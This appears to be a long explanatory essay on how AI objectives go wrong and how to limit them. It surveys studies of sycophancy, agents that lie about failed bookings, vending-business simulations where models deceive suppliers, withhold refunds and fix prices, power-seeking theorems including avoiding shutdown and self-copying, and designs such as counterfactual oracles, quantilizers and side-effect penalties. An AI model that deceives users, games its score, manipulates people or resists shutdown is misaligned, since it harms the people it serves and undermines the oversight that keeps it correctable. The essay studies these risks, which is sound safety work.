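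Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied a more extreme version of this incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users tended to rate it badly if it admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, 2% of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. After this training, it scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

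The remedies did not work reliably. Adding conventional safety data made little difference, even when it formed 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to detect. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and acknowledge that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users who reward bad advice would be enough to cause the problem.

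Some evidence comes from real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who talked to a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or take over their personal judgements. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though it was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. The potential for harm became more common over time, and conversations with more of it got higher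 ratings. Sharma and colleagues measured potential rather than actual harm, but a company that trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding conversations with more potential for harm.

Ratings are probably not the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Before any training on preferences between answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models seem to have learned much of their sycophancy earlier, from general text and from the example answers their developers chose.

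This does not refute OpenAI's explanation, since none of the three models learned from ChatGPT users' ratings. Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models rarely abandon a correct answer when challenged without an argument until after the later stages of training, which include both example answers and preferences. People do reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy therefore needs to check the example answers as well as the ratings.

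### Dennett's worry about dependence

Dennett (2015) warned in *The Singularity* of a danger that requires no faulty reward. He argued that people were about to hand control to "basically clueless machines" and give them authority "far beyond their competence". He thought this would happen gradually because each step makes sense. Few people would do a long calculation by hand when a calculator is faster and almost always right. If a diagnostic system becomes more reliable than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

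Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing over the drudgery of thought as long as people kept their own skills and did not overestimate what the machines understood, but he doubted that either would be easy. In the 2019 essay, he compared people to primates, which lost the ability to make vitamin C after they adopted a diet rich in fruit. On stage in Brooklyn, according to Brockman's transcript, he called the danger "the GPS problem magnified" and asked whether anyone in the audience still knew how to extract a square root by hand.

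Losing a skill matters more when people need that skill to check the answer. A radiologist who can no longer find a tumour on a scan will also struggle to notice that a program has missed one. People who can no longer work out a square root by hand can still check a calculator's answer by multiplying it by itself.

Dennett supported his prediction about skills with everyday examples and did not measure anyone's ability. The comparison with vitamin C is also loose, since primates permanently lost the ability to make it, whereas a driver who has forgotten how to read a map can learn again. But relearning takes time, which people may not have if a tool fails suddenly. Dennett thought an internet crash, for example, could cause enough panic to destroy society within days.

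Dennett had somewhat better evidence that people overestimate what machines understand. ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, persuaded people that they were having a heart-to-heart conversation, which dismayed its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum. The Claude conversations provide more recent evidence of reliance. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them, handing over a task that many people would consider their own. The conversations do not show whether those users could have written the messages themselves, or whether they became less able to afterwards.

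### Protection from a person in the loop

A person in the loop still has to notice when an answer is wrong. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, involving real people, which found that training on human feedback can lead language models to mislead the people rating them, who then give incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. The training rewarded whatever won the raters' approval, including wrong answers that looked right. Yang and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models misled novices trying to solve problems. Dennett feared that people who let their skills lapse would end up in much the same position as those novices.

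People who cannot tell whether an answer is correct can still reject one that is plainly absurd or that would require them to do something they know is wrong. They can also delay a decision, and someone remains responsible for it. These help, but they offer little protection against an answer that is plausible but wrong.

Good individual judgement does not always help either. In the bridge example, every driver who avoids a predicted jam may be choosing sensibly, but together they make the forecast wrong. No driver can prevent this, but the developers could, because they can compare traffic on days with and without a published forecast.

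People can check a system's answers more effectively when they have information that does not come from the system. The user in the booking experiment could not see that the tool had failed, and would have needed only a confirmation directly from the airline to check the booking. A radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the program's suggestion, so that a disagreement at least prompts a second look.

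## What changes when a system can carry out its own solutions

When an AI system only gives a radiologist a second opinion, the patient is protected because nothing happens until the radiologist decides. A flawed objective can do more harm when a system acts on its own answers than when it only gives advice. There are four reasons for this, which a hypothetical building can illustrate.

A building's owner has a program minimise the electricity used for cooling, and the program's score counts only kilowatt-hours. A clinic on the ground floor keeps vaccines in a cold room cooled by the same system. At first the program only prints suggestions for the caretaker. Its top suggestion is to let the whole building get hot, which the caretaker ignores because he works there too.

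### Four effects of acting

Connecting the program to the plant gives it more solutions to choose from. No caretaker would stop the cold-room fan for forty seconds in every minute, all night long, but a program can. Let $A$ be the plans that a person would be willing and able to carry out, and $B$ the larger set that the connected program can carry out itself. If $S$ is the score, then

$$\max_{b \in B} S(b) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} S(a)$$

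because every plan in $A$ is also in $B$. The best available score can therefore only rise or stay the same, but the plan that achieves it may be much worse for whatever the score leaves out, as it is here for the vaccines.

The program also acts faster than a person would. If it adjusts the plant every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day. A caretaker who reads the log each morning may find that a bad strategy has already run for 288 steps, each too small for anyone in the building to notice.

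Nobody reviews each step before it happens, either. Suppose one adjustment in a thousand would damage something, and a caretaker who had to approve every adjustment would catch nine out of ten of the harmful ones. At 288 adjustments a day, a harmful one would get past him about every 35 days. Without his review, one would go through about every three and a half days. This overstates how much the caretaker would help, since hardly anyone could check 288 adjustments a day carefully.

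Finally, some effects are permanent. An overheated office can be comfortable again within an hour, but vaccines that warmed up overnight are ruined even if someone corrects the program in the morning. Revising the objective as problems appear is therefore a weaker remedy, because a revision only improves what happens afterwards. Wiener's 1960 warning was about machines whose actions are both fast and irreversible.

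### Google's data-centre cooling

Google gave a real program much the same task and moved it from advice to action in two stages. In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the equipment that cools the servers in Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. DeepMind announced that the system had cut the cooling bill by 40%, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives a similar figure for the energy saved on cooling.

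Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators had learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without making the changes by hand.

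In the version Google announced in August 2018, the system takes a snapshot of the plant from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picks the one with the lowest predicted use that meets safety constraints. It sends the settings to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them.

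Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. For example, the system discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions, and the plant reverts to a neutral state if the system breaks a safety constraint. The older rule-based controls remain as a backup, and operators can take over at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

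Under direct control, the energy needed for each unit of cooling improved on past performance by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months. This is less than the 40% from the advisory stage, which is consistent with the decision to narrow the range, but the two figures may have different baselines. Both figures come from the companies that built the system.

The system also found methods its operators had not expected. In winter, for example, it produced colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Like AlphaGo's move 37, this was harmless, because the constraints had brought the objective close to what Google wanted and the system could only change cooling settings. Most of those changes could also be reversed five minutes later.

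### Trials in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google then tried the approach in other people's buildings, working with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the trials in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. One site was a university campus, and the other was a mixed-use site with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic, where demand for cooling varied far more than in a data centre.

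The reward $r_t$ was minus the energy that the cooling plant used in each five-minute step. Written out, the problem was

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \le a_t \le y, \qquad c(s_t, \dots, s_{T_c}) \le u$$

where $\pi$ is the system's way of choosing actions and $a_t$ is its choice of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. The first constraint keeps those settings within limits, and the system can guarantee that it will. The second concerns later sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water that reaches the building, and the system can only predict those.

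The constraints specify much of the intended goal. With the reward alone, the best action would be to switch the plant off, since it would then use no energy.

At each step, the system generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained separately on the same data, predicted the energy use and sensor readings that would follow from each combination. The system treated disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. It discarded combinations that might break a constraint, allowing a wider margin where the networks disagreed. From the rest, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time, it instead tried a promising combination whose predictions were uncertain, to learn more.

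Each trial lasted three months. The system and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as well as Trane's controller did. Both controllers sometimes broke some of those limits.

Writing down the constraints was one of the hardest parts. The system had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. Building managers could recognise a problem when they saw one, but they found it very difficult to list every problem in advance. They had never needed to, because the old controller did only what its programmers had written. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and ruled out every action, and the system then handed control of the plant back to the old controller.

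Learning to act also differed from learning to predict. The old controller had rarely changed some of its settings, so a network trained on its records could achieve a low loss by predicting energy use from the weather and the demand while ignoring the settings, which made it useless for choosing them. Luo and colleagues tested whether the networks' predictions changed in the right direction when a setting changed. They also stopped training on the old records, although these contained about ten times as much data as the new system had produced by trying things out.

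One of the system's discoveries was how to adjust for a disagreement between two temperature sensors. Water leaving the plant was supposed to be no warmer than 45°F, as measured by a main sensor. The sensor inside one of the cooling machines read 2°F higher than the main one, so a machine set to 45°F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. The system learned to set the machine to 47°F, which saved energy and kept the main reading at 45°F. This was sensible if the main sensor was accurate, but if it had been reading 2°F too low, the same setting would have sent out water that was too warm while every constraint appeared to hold.

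In 2026 there was still little public evidence that such systems were used more widely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats Luo and colleagues' work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller learned this way and did not just predict and optimise. Data Centre Magazine (2026) nevertheless says that the Google system uses reinforcement learning, and repeats the 40% figure from 2016.

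This disagreement is partly about the label, because Luo and colleagues call their predict-and-choose method reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to Google's. The practical obstacle is the work each new site requires. Luo and colleagues found that no standard algorithm worked without major changes, and they needed close help from cooling engineers.

### A simulated vending business

Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine, to test whether models could stay coherent over long periods. Each task was easy, such as ordering stock or setting a price, but performance often broke down over time. Backlund and Petersson noted that the skills being tested, acquiring capital and managing resources, could also serve harmful purposes.

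The start-up Andon Labs runs a harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that a model manages the business for a simulated year, deals with suppliers who may try to exploit it, and receives a score averaged over five runs. The model starts with $500, and its score depends only on its final bank balance. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

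By early 2026, some models had become good at this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average balance of about $8,017, against about $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Inc. reports. Claude's instructions were to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance, according to Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It agreed prices with competitors, falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and exploited another player's desperation. It also lied to customers about refunds, in one case offering a customer $3.50 back and then deciding not to pay it.

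Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that two later models, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, behaved much like Opus 4.6, whereas Opus 4.8's only misconduct was fixing prices, which it did less often. Opus 4.8 also earned less, but this does not show that honesty reduced its earnings. At its highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and so had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which may have hurt its performance.

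The dishonesty returned with the next model. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper rival quote when dealing with a supplier. It also planned to dictate a competitor's prices by supplying his stock, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

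Claude Opus 5 set a record of about $11,182 for running the business alone in July 2026. In that month's Arena round, TechFeed puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, yet later proposed similar arrangements. It broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol, and paid its Arena customers only $8.54 in refunds. Days earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as less deceptive than its other recent models, so a model's behaviour in one kind of test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

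The bank balance does not measure honesty or legality, just as the cooling reward does not measure comfort. In the cooling trials, engineers made up for this by placing 83 constraints on a system that could adjust 12 settings. Writing such a list would be much harder for a system that can send any email to anyone. A rule against false claims of exclusivity would not have stopped Fable 5 from inventing a quote, and rules against both would not have stopped it from making a competitor dependent on its supplies.

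The account balance is also a poor measure of how an agent behaved. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for vending agents, points out that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. Money from an honest sale and money from a withheld refund look the same in the account. Andon Labs found the dishonesty by reading what the models wrote.

However, a simulation is limited evidence. No real customer lost $3.50, and a model could reasonably read "whatever it takes" as permission to ignore ordinary standards of conduct. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation, and it may have treated the exercise as a game in which bluffing a supplier is harmless. Real businesses also face courts, reviews and customers who do not come back, and a model might respond to those.

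But the instruction did not force the models to cheat. Andon Labs also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena and refunded every customer who asked, although it joined price cartels. The objective allowed dishonesty, and how dishonestly a model acted depended on its training.

Andon Labs also runs real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* covers seven, which had taken more than $14,000 in sales from over 500 users, and describes how the company monitors them for deception and power-seeking. These machines better test how a model treats real people, but a model running one has less to gain by cheating than it does in the simulated year, because the sums are small and the supervision is close.

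METR's August 2026 report on the July break-in at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face suggests that systems pursuing a score can also cause harm outside a simulation. OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the program scoring their test worked.

### Why many objectives favour keeping options open

Money, a dependent competitor and knowledge of how a test is scored are all useful for many different goals. Bostrom and others have argued that capable systems with very different final goals would therefore tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including gaining resources and surviving. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

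Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by asking how well an agent in a given situation could do, on average, if someone picked its goal at random. For a situation $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of possible reward functions $R$,

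$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent could expect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$ now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into an average per step.

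Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three others. The agent stays permanently at the outcome it reaches, and only the outcomes carry any reward. The four rewards are drawn independently and at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each outcome has the same chance of being the best, and three of the four are on the right, so an agent that always makes the best choice goes right three-quarters of the time.

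The agent also has more power in the right-hand room according to the formula. The best of three such draws has an expected value of $3/4$, whereas a single draw averages $1/2$. The $3/4$ matches the share of agents that go right only because every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under another distribution, the power of the room would usually change, but the agent would still go right three times in four as long as ties had zero probability.

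Turner and colleagues counted rearrangements of rewards so that their result would not depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is behind the right-hand door. The general theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, then, under some conditions on how the two sets are separated from the rest, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

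The application to shutdown worries people most. If the only outcome behind the left door is being switched off for good, most reward functions make it best to avoid that door. Turner and colleagues use the example of Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player dies on touching a ghost. Staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available, so most reward functions favour it, including many that have nothing to do with the game's usual score. Keeping options open can also be benign. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room will tend to avoid breaking a vase because it can't undo the damage.

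How far ahead a system looks strongly affects how much reason it has to acquire things that will be useful later. In the paper's main example, an agent with a discount factor of zero cares only about the next step and is equally likely to go either way. The cooling system in Luo and colleagues' trials predicted energy use only 15 minutes ahead, so it had little to gain from anything that would not be useful until next month. A model running a vending business for a year has much more reason to prepare for later.

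### How much the theorems show

The theorems apply to agents that always choose optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold in more realistic cases, but they had not proved it. They also said they did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense takes power away from others.

Later work relaxed the first assumption, that the agent is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that a similar result holds for a wide range of decision procedures whose choices can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing some parameter. These include any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The result may therefore apply to a trained program that is good at its task but not optimal.

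A harder problem is that "most objectives" means most of the rearrangements, each counted once, and designers do not choose among these at random. The bare cooling reward is one of the exceptions, since the plant would score best by being switched off and using no energy. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem gives a reason to worry about an objective nobody has thought about, but once somebody has written an objective down, looking at what it rewards is more informative.

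Three philosophers have questioned how far such results support predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems leave too large a gap. For AI systems to threaten humanity, they would have to be likely to pursue power, not merely find it useful, and to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Going through the door with three outcomes falls far short of that. Theorems about doors cannot close the gap, because doing so requires facts about what a real system can do and who could stop it.

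In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later, which agrees with the example of the doors. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concluded that the biases he did find support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

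Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts whether it helps predict behaviour. It is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Two doors are easy to rank if one offers more outcomes than the other. A vending company can't rank a second machine against an exclusive contract with a supplier in this way, because the better choice depends on what it wants to do next. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because that much power would serve almost any goal.

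These replies weaken the argument from random goals, but they don't show that any particular system is safe. Fable 5's plan for its competitor came from the goal of making money, not from a randomly chosen objective. Controlling a competitor's supplies is a well-known way to make money, and human businesses have often done it, so the theorems are hardly needed to explain the plan.

Yufei He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, tested language models for such intermediate goals. They suspected that direct reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, would encourage these goals more than training on human preferences does. They compared models trained with direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human preferences, using a set of test scenarios called InstrumentalEval. The initial results were consistent with their suspicion.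 In some cases, a model asked to make money also tried to copy itself without being asked.

The comparison is inconclusive because the models differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning. A response to a short test scenario is also weak evidence of what a model would do over months with a real bank account. A better test would compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did, but let both versions run the same business for a year.

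## Methods for limiting power and scope

A model that runs a business for a year can make plans that would be useless to a cooling program that looks 15 minutes ahead. Designers can therefore make a system safer without perfecting its objective, by limiting its means or its incentive to use them.

### Oracles and tools

The simplest limit is to let a system only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call such a system an oracle. They concluded that it might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, because people read its answers and act on them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could manipulate its users or make them dependent on it. The paper still ranks oracles as strictly safer than general AI, since a less restricted system could also do anything an oracle could do by talking.

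Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that this picture of a dangerous mind in a box overlooked a more ordinary design, which he called "tool AI". The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. A tool AI would similarly score the possibilities, display its conclusions clearly and let the user decide whether to act on them. It would not need to be confined, because it would have no goals of its own.

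A tool that picks one plan out of billions has to rank them by some criterion, and if the criterion is incomplete, the top-ranked plan may be a bad one. A driver can see that a route goes through a lake, but a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps, and few people could check them all. Karnofsky's answer was that the tool should also show how it reached its conclusions, which is easier for mapping software than for a large neural network. His design at least lets a person refuse a plan before it is carried out, but a programmer can easily remove that safeguard by adding a line of code that carries out the top suggestion.

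Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, doubts that a tool could ever have the abilities people want from general AI. He thinks the trade-off between autonomy and control is unavoidable, and that any range in which people could have enough of both is probably narrow. By an autonomous system he means one with values and needs of its own. A system doesn't need these to be very good at a single task, since AlphaZero plays Go better than any human while pursuing a goal its makers chose. It is much less clear whether a system would need them for work as open-ended as running a company.

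### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for an oracle design that would be safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent and had the goal of escaping. Their main design relies on occasional "erasures", in which a random device hides an answer before anyone reads it. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the hidden answer against it and gives the oracle its reward. If the answer is not erased, the oracle is shut down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

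Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer and $E$ an erasure. With squared error as the score, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\left[-(F-o)^2 \mid E\right]$$

An answer can influence $F$ only through its readers, and nobody reads it when $E$ happens. The oracle can therefore raise its reward only by making $o$ as accurate as possible. The best choice is $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average outcome when nobody has seen the answer. Any answer that people read earns zero reward, so the oracle gains nothing by using it to influence them.

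*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents an oracle in a causal diagram with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in one copy but not in the other. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has nothing to gain from changing the one where people do.

In the earlier bridge example, a counterfactual oracle predicts that 6,000 cars would cross if nobody saw its forecast. Once the forecast is published, 3,000 cross. The forecast is wrong about the actual traffic, but the town learns from it how many people want to cross. Sometimes people need this kind of forecast. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, someone who asks about future risks hopes the answer will help prevent them.

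Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If the network predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. This confirms the arithmetic, but a network this small could not have tried to manipulate anyone.

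The oracle also learns only when its answer is erased. If the device hides one in a hundred morning traffic forecasts, the developers get fewer than four scored forecasts a year, and the town has no forecast on those days. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the system uses for planning, so no real answer is lost.

The design also restricts which questions people can ask. Somebody has to be able to score the answer without reading it, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors will test the treatment anyway. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict what would happen after they read the second one's answer, which would bring back the incentive to predict a world shaped by oracles.

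The harder objection is to the assumption that the oracle cares only about its reward. An oracle that had picked up another goal in training could still use its answers to pursue that goal, and a reward of zero would not deter it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is less exposed to this problem because it limits the answers themselves. The oracle chooses from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as yes and no, or the names of companies on a stock exchange. Longer answers are harder to check. Even if people trust all 32 possible 5-bit messages, two oracles that each supply half of an answer can produce 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to verify and reward each part before asking for the next. Because people read these answers, the answers can also be self-fulfilling, as when an oracle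 names a share and investors rush to buy it.

Confining one AI system does not stop someone else from building an unconfined one. Chalmers, replying to critics of an earlier essay on superintelligence, thought it probably inevitable that someone would eventually do so, and said it would be better if the first unconfined system were benign.

### Quantilizers

Another approach leaves the system free to act but stops it from searching for the best plan. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, developed this approach in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash.

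Taylor's quantilizer needs a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each plan under a trusted source, for example how likely a human is to choose it. The system ranks the plans by its score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the human, and as $q$ approaches zero, it comes closer to maximising the score, though only among plans that a human might choose.

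The safety bound takes two lines. Throwing away everything outside the top fraction scales up the probability of what is left by $1/q$, so the probability $Q(a)$ that the system picks plan $a$ satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Adding this up over the set $B$ of all disastrous plans gives

$$Q(B) \le \frac{D(B)}{q} = \frac{0.001}{0.01} = 0.1$$

if one plan in 1,000 is disastrous and the system samples from the top 1%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 10,000 equally likely plans, 10 are disastrous and 100 are in the top 1%. In the worst case all 10 are among those 100, and the system picks one of them a tenth of the time. If a disastrous plan has the highest score of all, a maximiser picks it every time.

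The same argument applies to harms of any size. If a plan's hidden harm is never negative, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of plans has at most 100 times the expected harm of imitating the human. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap on each plan's probability gets a higher expected score.

*when to use quantilization* argues that a more obvious compromise, maximising the score minus a penalty for unusual plans, does not give the same protection. It explains that the bound depends on choosing a plan at random, whereas such a system still settles on a single plan, which may be the one that does enormous hidden harm.

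Best-of-$n$ selection, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, is close to a quantilizer and is already in use. An answer $a$ can be selected only if it is among the $n$ that the model writes, so the probability of selecting it is at most $nD(a)$, where $D(a)$ is its probability in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case bound as sampling from the top 1%. In those experiments, the quality of answers eventually fell as $n$ grew. The bound does not rule this out, because it loosens in proportion to $n$.

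Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simple games, each with a flawed score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. Carey and a volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations over about four hours, and the quantilizers learned from the ones with the best scores. Judged by the true aim of each game, the quantilizers beat the ordinary learner in all three. Compared with plain imitation, sampling from the top 1% gave a clear improvement for the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, a car on a hill and a pinball table.

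Carey also showed that Taylor's guarantee on overall performance needs an assumption about what the score leaves out. If the omissions can only make a plan worse than its score, good demonstrations cannot contain much hidden harm. But if some demonstrations were far better than their scores, their hidden benefits could offset a lot of hidden harm in the average. The top 1% might then contain the harm without the benefits, so only imitating the demonstrations keeps a guarantee.

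Repetition is a more practical problem. If the chance of disaster really is 10% for each decision, the chance of at least one disaster in thirty independent decisions is 96%. To keep the total bound at 10% over a month of daily decisions, the system would have to sample from the top 30%, which is much closer to copying a person. *quantilal control for finite mdps* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably efficient algorithm, but it doesn't remove this trade-off.

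A quantilizer's safety and usefulness also depend on $D$. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and notes that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. It also notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. A uniform distribution over plans is a poor base. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that a quantilizer using one still tends to favour the larger set of outcomes for most goals, as the optimal agents did with the two doors. Human behaviour is a better base in this respect, since few caretakers would respond to a high electricity bill by taking over the power station, but it only helps with tasks that humans already do tolerably well.

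### Penalties for side effects

Designers can also charge a system for whatever it disturbs on the way to its goal. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability, which measures how many situations an action puts out of reach. Let $\rho(x; s)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more quickly the system could get from situation $x$ to situation $s$. The penalty at time $t$ is

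$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s'_t; s) - \rho(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the actual situation, $s'_t$ is a baseline for comparison, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all situations. Moving a vase costs little because the system can move it back. Breaking it costs more, because every situation that contains an intact vase is now unreachable.

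The following year Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which asks how an action changes the system's ability to achieve other goals. In simplified form, the system's reward becomes

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well it could do at the $i$-th of $N$ auxiliary goals after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value matters, because it makes the system pay for gaining ability as well as for losing it.

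Suppose the cooling program in the building with the vaccine store has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 points if it does nothing. Cooling the offices less reduces the value of one goal by one point, and switching off the cold room reduces the value of the other to zero. The table shows the resulting reward, with invented savings.

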